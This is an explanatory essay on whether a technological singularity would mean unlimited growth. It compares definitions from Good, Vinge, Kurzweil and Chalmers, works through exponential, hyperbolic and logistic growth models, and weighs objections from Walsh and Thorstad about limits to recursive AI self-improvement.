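# Whether a technological singularity would mean unlimited growth, and what bounded growth predicts

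## What "singularity" and "unlimited growth" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period of technological change so fast that people can no longer use earlier trends to predict what comes next. Most people who expect a singularity think AI will cause it, because AI systems that can do AI research could design better AI systems, which could design better ones still. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, and in 2026 leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic announced that the singularity had begun.

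In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. The name can therefore suggest that a technological singularity must also involve something infinite, and that the idea should be dismissed because nothing physical grows to infinity. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, complains of this inference in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Whether the inference is fair depends on what "singularity" and "unlimited" mean, and people use both words loosely.

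### One word, several ideas

The mathematical sense of "singularity" is the easiest to define. Take y = 1/x. As x shrinks towards zero, y eventually exceeds any number you choose. At x = 0 the function has no value, because division by zero is undefined. When the variable is time, a function that behaves this way has a finite-time singularity, meaning that it exceeds every finite level before a fixed date. A real process may not follow the equation all the way to that date. Sandberg points out that the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity merely mark where those theories stop applying.

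The mathematician John von Neumann brought the word "singularity" into discussions of technology as a metaphor, without an equation. In 1958 his colleague Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation in which accelerating progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before.

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for a singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than itself. Good called the resulting feedback process an "intelligence explosion", but his definition doesn't specify how far the process runs.

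Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the singularity its present name. His own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates the first use in print to a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), the text that people still quote, described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to trigger this change between 2005 and 2030; without it, he thought there would be only "a glut of technical riches". His claim is about the limits of human foresight, and a process can be unpredictable without being infinite or even especially large.

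The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term and changed its meaning again. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He supports this with several trend lines, estimating that the rate at which new technical approaches replace old ones doubles every decade and that the power of information technologies doubles about every year. He adds that the growth rates "will still be finite" and will only look vertical to people living through them.

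Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who sorted these ideas into schools, noted that their modest versions support each other but their strong versions conflict. If someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict what computers will do in 2099, the forecast contradicts Vinge's view that people can't see past the arrival of minds smarter than their own. It also contradicts Good's explosion, because progress should depart from the old trend once machines do the research.

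Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature: accelerating change, self-improving technology, intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a phase transition to new forms of organisation, a crisis of excessive complexity, an inflexion point, and infinite progress. The last two matter most here because growth starts to slow after an inflexion point, which contradicts infinite progress.

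In the "inflexion point" sense, a singularity is the moment when growth along an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down, so the definition assumes a ceiling. Sandberg reports that D. J. LePoire fitted such a curve to the history of physics and found its midpoint in 1925. Oddly, this would mean that physics had its singularity a century ago and nobody remarked on it. Yudkowsky objects that this definition comes with no argument for why the moment should be interesting.

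"Infinite progress" means that the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time. Sandberg writes, "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible". The one possible exception he gives is the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which a collapsing universe reaches an infinite information state at its final moment, though its inhabitants would never experience reaching it. Of the nine meanings, then, one requires infinity, one requires a ceiling, and the other seven require neither.

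Usage in 2026 fits the same pattern. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that "We're now, like, in the singularity", which ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined it almost identically, as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that the singularity had begun, in a speech printed in *Import AI 477* (2026). Clark quoted Vinge and meant progress too quick for people to keep up with. Critics of the singularity hypothesis also argue against a claim of finite growth. According to a summary of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad takes the hypothesis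 to be that AI systems' general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate "for a sustained period" and pass the human level by orders of magnitude (several factors of ten).

### Four claims about growth

"Unlimited growth" is no tidier. At least four different claims about a quantity's future travel under that phrase or its denial:

1. Infinite in finite time: the quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date.
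2. Growth without end: the quantity passes every finite level if given enough time, but is finite at every date.
3. A distant ceiling: the quantity never exceeds some finite level, and that level is many orders of magnitude above today's.
4. A near ceiling: the quantity never exceeds some finite level within about a factor of ten of today's.

Unlimited growth can be slow. A quantity that gains one unit per century eventually passes every finite level. Growth can also continue forever below a ceiling. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, ... rises at every step but never reaches 1. So even if progress never stops, it may still have a limit.

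Economists distinguish the two unbounded cases. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, call infinite output in finite time a "Type II growth explosion". In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound, but output is finite at every date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, draws the same distinction for AI and argues that researchers have neglected growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

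Hardly anyone forecasts that output will become infinite in finite time. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a study from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, treats growth of 30% a year as a serious possibility, but it lists output "going to infinity in finite time" among the implausible implications that count against models of explosive growth. People disagree about the other three claims, and "growth is bounded" covers two of them that have almost nothing in common in practice. Someone who expects a near ceiling expects this century's technology to stay close to today's, while someone who expects a distant one can accept everything Good, Vinge and Kurzweil foresaw and still believe that growth will eventually reach a limit.

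### Growth of what

Any ceiling on growth applies to a particular quantity. People arguing about the singularity switch between at least five: the capability of AI systems, the information people and machines store, the information they process, economic output, and energy use.

Storage and processing come apart most cleanly. Physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, though the limit is generous: Sandberg puts it at about 10^43 bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre. But a computer with a full memory can overwrite it and carry on. Its store has stopped growing while its running total of calculations climbs for as long as the machine runs. The same example separates a rate from a total, since a machine stuck at a fixed number of operations per second still piles up operations. (Whether it could run forever is a question about energy.)

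Economic output is also distinct from energy use. Output is a sum of values, and a better medicine or program can be worth more than the old one without taking more energy to make. Growth in value without matching growth in energy and materials is called decoupling. An energy ceiling caps output only if each unit of output needs some fixed minimum of energy, and much of the dispute about economic limits is over whether it does. If there is such a minimum, output can't exceed the maximum available energy divided by that minimum. Otherwise, output could in principle keep rising on a flat energy supply.

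Knowledge may also have a limit. Sandberg considers the possibility that nature contains only a finite number of useful facts, so that discovery slows as fewer remain to be found, and remarks that other forms of value might keep growing afterwards. Two linked quantities can also both grow without limit but at very different rates. Under what Sandberg calls Rescher's law, the cumulative number of first-rate scientific findings is proportional to the logarithm of the investment in them. If that is right, investment that doubles every decade yields the same number of first-rate findings each decade, so the cumulative total grows only linearly.

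Growth can continue after the technique behind it reaches its limit, if another technique takes over. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 but computing power per dollar to keep growing. He reasoned that integrated circuits were already the fifth technology to carry that trend, which he traced back to the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. A sixth may or may not follow, so the end of the fifth would not by itself show that the trend is over.

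Capability is the quantity people care about most, but it is also the hardest to measure because it has no agreed unit. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so a curve that flattens there shows only that the test can't measure further improvement. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, holds that intelligence is multidimensional, with a lot of progress along some dimensions and not much along others. He doubts that any single moment will stand out as the singularity. Multidimensionality is a good reason to distrust any graph that plots "intelligence" on a single axis, but it doesn't establish a ceiling on any of the dimensions.

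### Three curves that start alike

Three growth laws are central to this debate, and one example illustrates all of them. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year, which compounds to slightly more than 10% over a full year.

In exponential growth, the percentage rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same time. If x = e^(0.1t), with t in years, each doubling takes about 6.9 years.

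In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to x, so if it is 10% a year when x is 1, it is 20% when x is 2 and 100% when x is 10. The formula for this example is x = 1/(1 − t/10), where t is time in years. The first doubling takes five years, the second takes two and a half, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within ten years, and the formula has a finite-time singularity at year 10.

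In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. With a ceiling of 1,000, the rate is 10% × (1 − x/1,000), and the formula for x over time is x = 1,000/(1 + 999e^(−0.1t)).

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.46 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 | 2.71 |
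| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.71 |
| 40 | 54.6 | no meaning | 51.8 |
| 69 | 992 | no meaning | 498 |
| 100 | 22,026 | no meaning | 957 |

The hyperbolic curve can be told apart from the exponential within a few years, but the logistic curve is much harder to distinguish. After forty years and a fiftyfold rise, it is only 5% below the exponential. It reaches half its ceiling at about year 69. At this inflexion point, the quantity gains 25 units a year, its maximum, although its percentage growth rate has already dropped to 5%.

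Growth can be faster than exponential and still never become infinite. The curve x = e^(e^(0.1t) − 1), a version of one that Sandberg discusses, also starts at 1 with growth of 10% a year, but its percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. The value of x is 5.6 in year 10, about 600 in year 20 and about 194 million in year 30. It is finite at every date, but that would make little practical difference to people living through year 30. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of growth a Type I explosion.

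How long growth takes to reach a ceiling depends on the number of doublings needed, which is the base-2 logarithm of K for a ceiling K times today's level. A ceiling 1,000 times today's level is about ten doublings away, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. A ceiling a million times today's level is about twenty away. Making any ceiling a thousand times higher therefore adds only about ten doublings. In the logistic example, raising the ceiling from 1,000 to 1,000,000 moves the halfway point from year 69 to year 138. If hyperbolic growth ran unhindered until it hit the ceiling, the same change would delay arrival by less than four days.

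Kurzweil tells a parable to show how exponential growth deceives, but it also shows that bounded growth can be disastrous. Lily pads on a lake double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water, goes on holiday, and returns a few weeks later to find the lake completely covered and all the fish dead. The pads had doubled seven times, multiplying 128-fold. The size of the lake limited their growth all along, but that limit did not protect the fish.

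The rule gives a number of doublings, and converting that to years requires a second assumption about how long each doubling takes. At the steady pace of the exponential example, growth would reach a near ceiling of ten times today's level in 23 years, and a ceiling of 10^30 times today's level in about 690 years. If each doubling takes longer than the one before, as may happen when every improvement needs more research than the last, ten more doublings could take centuries.

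## Whether the case for a singularity assumes unlimited growth

The case for a singularity requires AI to become far more intelligent than humans. It doesn't require that intelligence to grow without limit, and most people who argue for a singularity accept that it won't. It is easy to think the case assumes unlimited growth because, in the usual argument, one step leads to another of the same kind, with no stated end to the series.

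### Good's argument

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity* that these machines would also be better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, because people designed it. The same reasoning applies to that machine's successor and to the one after.

Read literally, this gives a series of machines with no last member, but not unlimited intelligence. A better designer can make a better machine only if a better machine is possible. If people had built the best one that physics allows, an ultraintelligent designer could at most copy it faster or more cheaply. The improvements may also get smaller, so that the machines could keep improving forever without ever passing some fixed limit. Good's conclusion that human intelligence "would be left far behind" requires more than a rising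 series, but a large finite gap is enough. He declined to describe the later machines: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The form of the argument also proves less than it seems to. In a 2012 reply to critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers offers a parody suggested by a teacher's remark. He defines a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of a teacher's work, so a superteacher could produce better teachers still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one. As possible reasons, Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to train a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the human brain can absorb only so much. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different in these respects.

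### Chalmers's version

Chalmers defines three levels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

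It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue.

Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should manage it faster. For premise 2 he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. Human reproduction can't be extended in this way, he says, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent babies, but programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm.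 The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers answered that for this premise "small finite extendibility is enough", because AI+ is only one step above AI.

Premise 3 introduces a long series of systems. The series starts with AI₁, the first system more intelligent than its creator, and the assumption is that each system AIₙ creates an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least a fixed amount, δ. This minimum fills the gap in Good's reasoning, because the gains can't shrink toward zero as intelligence approaches a ceiling. To justify it, Chalmers needs his "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

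The word "always" in the thesis would imply endless growth, but Chalmers withdraws it. He writes that one might reasonably doubt that the thesis holds "all the way to infinity", so he limits it to a certain class of systems and to some number of steps, such as 100, provided that is enough to reach superintelligence (AI++). His conclusion would therefore still be true if growth stopped at that point. If AI++ takes a hundredfold rise in intelligence, for example, gains of 10% per generation would reach it in 49 generations, and doublings would reach it in seven.

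Chalmers can also make the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single measurable thing, which partly answers Marcus's objection that it has many dimensions. This version works for any ability G, perhaps programming, such that systems with more G can build systems with proportionately more still. It also works for any ability H that people care about and that rises, however slowly, when G rises far enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G increases with each generation and eventually raises H too. This version also requires only a finite number of steps. If a hundredfold rise in H required a thousandfold rise in G, gains in G of 10% per generation would produce it in 73 generations.

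Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to a singularity into three groups. Structural obstacles would stop intelligence from amplifying itself. Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or each gain may be smaller than the last. Correlation obstacles would keep growth in the self-amplifying ability from improving other abilities that matter, so that programs got better at programming but not at science or making peace. Manifestation obstacles would keep anyone from using the capacity they have, through war, shortage of energy or money, reluctance, or a ban. Chalmers thinks reluctance and deliberate prevention are the most likely of these to stop an explosion. He also notes that most feedback loops in nature eventually stop because they lack resources such as energy, but he argues that foreseeable energy supplies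 should last for many generations of AI+.

Chalmers includes limits on intelligence and on resources in his own list of obstacles. They defeat his argument only if they are too low to allow AI++.

### How fast the gains may shrink

Chalmers takes diminishing returns the most seriously of the structural obstacles. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on. McDermott raised the same objection, arguing that ever smaller increases converge on a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series because every step must be at least δ. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real AI systems would keep producing steps of that size.

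To see how much depends on the answer, suppose the first successor is 10% more intelligent than its designer and AI++ means 100 times the starting level.

| Gain per generation | Ceiling, as a multiple of the start | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | none | 49 |
| 10%, 9.9%, 9.8%, ... (each gain 1% smaller than the last) | about 17,000 | 65 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... (10% divided by the generation's number) | none | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
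| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... (each gain half the last) | about 1.21 | never |

Unlimited growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intelligence explosion. If each gain is 1% smaller than the last, growth has a ceiling, but AI++ still arrives, only sixteen generations later than it would with constant gains. If each gain is 10% divided by the generation's number, growth has no ceiling, but reaching AI++ would take about two trillion years at one generation per second.

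However, the table also shows that proponents need the gains to shrink slowly. With a first gain of 10%, a hundredfold rise becomes impossible if each gain is more than about 2% smaller than the one before. If the first successor is twice as intelligent as its designer, the limit is about 18%. Nobody has measured the actual rate of decline, and it would be hard to know what to measure, but a modest rate is enough to prevent AI++.

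### What it would take for growth to be endless

To get growth without end out of Chalmers's argument, one would have to restore the word "always". However intelligent a system already was, it would have to be able to build a successor better by some minimum ratio, and it would have to find the energy and materials to do so. (Slowly shrinking gains would also do, as the table shows, provided that they add up to more than any finite amount.)

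Reaching infinity by a fixed date requires a further assumption about time, which Chalmers also discusses. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Yudkowsky summarized it in 1996, in an essay whose argument he no longer endorses. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that AI systems do the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would occur in that time. If each new machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the four years.

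Chalmers says that such a process would truly deserve the name "singularity", but then says that physics forbids it. Nobody can expect the rule to hold indefinitely under relativity and quantum mechanics, or even in a classical universe with finite energy. Problems would arise early. By the 49th generation, when intelligence reaches 100 times its starting level, the designers would have about a fifth of a microsecond to do two years' worth of work, and light travels less than 70 metres in that time.

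The argument for AI++ doesn't need this acceleration. If every generation took a year, 49 of them would take 49 years, which still counts as "within decades". Chalmers defends only what he considers the core sense of "singularity", an explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity as the strict sense requires. He thinks both might rise to their physical limits, and he doubts that human brains are anywhere close to those limits.

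### Kurzweil, Moravec and others on limits

Kurzweil's forecasts are enormous but finite, although he is the proponent people most often suspect of believing in infinite growth. *The Six Epochs* predicts that the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000, and that by the century's end machine intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

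In the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that the Singularity "does not achieve infinite levels of computation, memory, or any other measurable attribute". He puts the universe's capacity at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, and mentions more speculative theories that would allow 10¹²⁰, which he also calls finite. By his figures, all the human brains of 2005 together managed about 10²⁶. The 10⁹⁰ limit is 64 orders of magnitude higher, or about 213 doublings.

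In the epilogue, Kurzweil reopens the question by suggesting that if a future civilisation could create and colonise other universes, its intelligence would "ultimately be capable of exceeding any specific finite level". He labels the idea speculative, and it amounts to a conditional claim of unlimited growth. He adds that this is exactly what one can say of singularities in mathematical functions, but he is mistaken. The function 1/x exceeds every finite level before x reaches zero, whereas a civilisation spreading from universe to universe would need unlimited time to do so, as would savings growing at 1% interest.

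Kurzweil was more cautious in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec about equations for the growth of knowledge, some of which reach infinity in finite time. He doubted that anyone could get infinite knowledge "from a finite world". Moravec observed that a finite universe has only finitely many states. If so, a mind inside it could only ever know finitely many different things.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the finite position of *The Singularity Is Near* and moves it to the introduction. He calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence, and still dates the event to around 2045. He doesn't expect rates of change to become infinite, "as exponential growth does not imply infinity". Strictly, this excludes infinity only at any particular date, since an exponential that never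 stopped would eventually pass every finite level. But he also describes a last stage in which intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter organised "at the ultimate density of computation". If there is an ultimate density, each kilogram of matter can do only a limited amount of computing, and once that limit is reached, computing can grow only by taking in more matter. At the book's rate for computing power per dollar, which is one doubling every sixteen months, 213 doublings would take 284 years.

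Other proponents do not assume infinite growth either. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects superintelligence and worries about it, wrote in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that Moore's law must eventually fail because physics limits how densely matter can store and process information.

### Which objections meet a claim that proponents make

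The computer scientist Toby Walsh begins *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017) by noting that a technological singularity is not a mathematical one, and that many proponents forecast only exponential growth, which is finite at every date. He is right, though he himself calls the point a quibble. It would count against someone who took Solomonoff's four-year series as a forecast, but not against Kurzweil, Vinge or Chalmers.

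Two of Walsh's six main arguments also concern absolute limits. No machine can exceed the speed of light, and no amount of computing power will solve an undecidable problem, one for which no general algorithm exists. Proponents accept both points. Such limits threaten a singularity only if they lie fairly close to human intelligence. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are near the limit, but little reason to think that it must be far above them. Chalmers would find it surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the limit. This is a real disagreement about how far away the limit is, though neither has much evidence.

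Walsh's argument from diminishing returns does challenge a claim that proponents make. He notes that if each generation improves by half of the last change, a system can improve itself infinitely often and never get beyond doubling its intelligence. (This assumes the first gain is half the starting level, since gains that keep halving add up to twice the first one.) Another argument, which he considers one of his strongest, is that people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at the task. A program that learns to recognise speech doesn't thereby get better at designing learning algorithms. In 2017 he added that deep learning had not improved itself and that every advance in its algorithms had been hard work for humans. That evidence is now dated. When Altman announced the singularity in 2026, ABC News explained it as the point where the technology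 can improve itself. Walsh's distinction still holds, since an AI system that helps with research may not bring proportionate gains.

Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought that people might have to program much of it themselves, "painfully". In Chalmers's terms, he accepts AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans) but rejects the quick step to AI++ (AI far more intelligent than humans).

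In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the evidence for sustained, accelerating growth across several orders of magnitude. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, and he says his objections don't show that a singularity is physically impossible. He called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the working paper, Thorstad (2022), but "undersupported" in the published article, which is a milder charge and easier to defend.

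Thorstad's objections are strongest against Chalmers's short argument for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argues that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by more than 10%. He cites Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average human, with only slightly less design ability, would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries still lay ahead, so it doesn't show whether returns hold up over a long series of improvements. He adds that Chalmers shifts from intelligence to design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still have had no idea how to design a computer.

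This objection succeeds. Chalmers needs proportionality for a few dozen steps at most, but Turing supplies only one step. Thorstad also warns that even a small rate of diminishing returns becomes large when it compounds over many cycles. The threshold of about 2% calculated above supports this, at least where the first gain is small. His other examples suggest that growth could soon reach a ceiling. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the processes in an algorithm but not the rest, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times faster, however much they speed up the nine-tenths.

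Chalmers also argues that even if human brains were close to the best possible algorithm, greater speed and greater numbers might produce something close to AI++. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Walsh, adapting Vinge, answers arguments from speed by saying that a faster-thinking dog still won't play chess. But Chalmers starts from geniuses, who can already do the work. His example is weak because it requires such a large speed-up, about 160 million times even with hundreds of copies working in parallel.

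Thorstad is less persuasive about how fast the growth has to be. He says that intelligence that doubled every two years would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and that most authors therefore have hyperbolic growth in mind. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousandfold increase at 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad is right that this assumption is extremely strong and needs equally strong evidence, but Chalmers doesn't make it. He allows decades for the step to AI++, so a thousandfold increase in twenty years would be fast enough for his argument.

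Thorstad's last objection is the one that could make even a distant ceiling matter. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad reports that in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance. Chalmers's argument can accommodate some of this, since it allows H, the ability people care about, to lag behind G, the ability that amplifies itself. But if H gained only one unit for every tenfold rise in computing power, raising it from 1 to 100 would take 10⁹⁹ times as much computing power, far more than the 64 orders of magnitude available in Kurzweil's universe.

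How worrying that is depends on the units of measurement. Strength at chess and Go is usually given as an Elo rating, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten. A steady gain in points is therefore an exponential gain in odds. Walsh and Chalmers both concede that exponential growth on one measure of intelligence can be linear on another. Chalmers responds that the measure must match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent", but nobody has yet produced such a measure.

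## When a growth equation reaches infinity in finite time

Chalmers's speed explosion can be described by an equation in which a quantity drives its own growth. In some equations of this kind the quantity reaches infinity in finite time, and in others it never does. A small change to an equation can move it from one group to the other. Mathematicians know exactly where the boundary lies, but nobody knows which side AI research would fall on.

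### Growth that feeds on itself

Let A be some measure of AI capability and dA/dt the speed at which it grows. The usual model is

dA/dt = kA^r

where the constant k sets the pace and the power r sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r = 0, the speed never changes and A grows in a straight line. If r = 1/2, A grows roughly as the square of time. If r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and A has a finite-time singularity.

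To see why, take r = 2 and ask how long A needs to reach a given height. Each small rise takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed, kA². Adding up these times from a starting level A₀ to a higher level A, which is what an integral does, gives

t = (1/k) × (1/A₀ − 1/A).

1/A stays above zero however large A becomes, so A passes every finite level before time 1/(kA₀). Solving for A gives A = A₀/(1 − kA₀t). With A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, this is the hyperbolic curve from the earlier example, which reaches infinity at year 10.

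The same method works for any r above 1 and gives a singularity at time 1/((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1)). With the same starting values, that is year 20 for r = 1.5, year 100 for r = 1.1 and year 1,000 for r = 1.01. The singularity comes later as r approaches 1 and disappears only when r reaches 1. Long before the singularity, the curve can look like an exponential. For r = 1.01, the curve and the exponential differ by less than 3% after 23 years, when both have grown about tenfold.

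### The exact boundary

Real feedback may not follow a power law. Ord therefore considers any rule dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of growth at level A. The time needed to climb from today's level to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, A has a singularity at t*. If it is infinite, A has none. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. (The speed must also stay above zero at every level, or growth would stop along the way.)

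When dA/dt = A², each doubling of A takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes one unit of time, infinitely many doublings take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 units, so A reaches infinity in finite time. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which has no finite total.

The rule dA/dt = A log A lies between the two. Starting from A = 2, the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, so the total time grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ⋯. The terms shrink towards zero, but their sum passes every finite number, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is the sum of the next four terms, the sum of the next eight, and so on. A therefore does not reach infinity in finite time. Its formula is A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential, which means that the exponent grows exponentially.

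If the logarithm is squared, so that dA/dt = A(log A)², the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... stays below 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and there is a singularity again. Ord describes a series of equations just below the boundary, none of which has a singularity. Setting dA/dt = A log A log(log A) gives triple exponential growth, and adding another nested logarithm gives quadruple exponential growth. Raising the last factor in any of these equations to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity.

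Ord admits that this is a narrow range for a real process to fall in. But A log A could arise naturally if its two factors had separate causes. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, their combined contribution is proportional to A log A.

### What Moravec and Kurzweil found

Between 1999 and 2003, Moravec and Kurzweil had already reached the same boundary. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) uses W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and assumes that equal additions to knowledge multiply speed by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people do the research, W grows at a constant rate and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also contribute, in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution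 is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which becomes infinite as t rises from negative values to zero.

Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions, expecting the singularity to disappear, but it still occurred at V = W². That assumption isn't extreme, since it holds if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. At V = W the singularity disappeared and growth was exponential. He couldn't solve the cases between V = W and V = W².

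Moravec solved these equations four years later in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He found that dx/dt = x^r has a singularity for any r above 1. Growth at dx/dt = x(1 + log x) is double exponential and has no singularity, but squaring the logarithm produces one again. He also worked through the first few steps of Ord's ladder and wondered where it ended.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, concedes that knowledge, W, reaches infinity in finite time if its growth rate is proportional to W raised to any power above 1. Kurzweil doubted that knowledge could become infinite, so he proposed that W grows at the rate W + W log W, which keeps it finite at any finite time. He justified the logarithm as a network effect. If the internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user, but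 not twice as valuable.

Kurzweil also reached a double exponential by assuming that the resources people devote to computing grow exponentially on their own. Sandberg asks why those resources wouldn't also grow with knowledge, and argues that any such feedback would restore the singularity. His claim is slightly too strong, because resources that grew only with the logarithm of knowledge would give W log W again, and so no singularity. But he is right that Kurzweil's result depends on an assumption Kurzweil doesn't defend.

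Kurzweil also cited figures for computing power, which he said doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. Over equal periods, doubling times shrink by a constant factor in a double exponential, which would make the middle figure about 1.7 years, and by a constant amount in a hyperbolic curve, which would make it 2 years. Three round numbers can't really distinguish 1.7 from 2, so they support neither curve over the other. Taken literally, though, they fit the hyperbola better, and if the three dates are 1905, 1955 and 2005, the doubling time reaches zero in 2055.

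Better data might not have given early warning of a singularity. Suppose Moravec's equation with both human and computer researchers were true, and computing speed doubled every two years while people did nearly all the work. Speed would be less than 1% above the exponential trend fourteen years before the singularity, and about 5% above it nine years before. The gap would become large only in the last few years.

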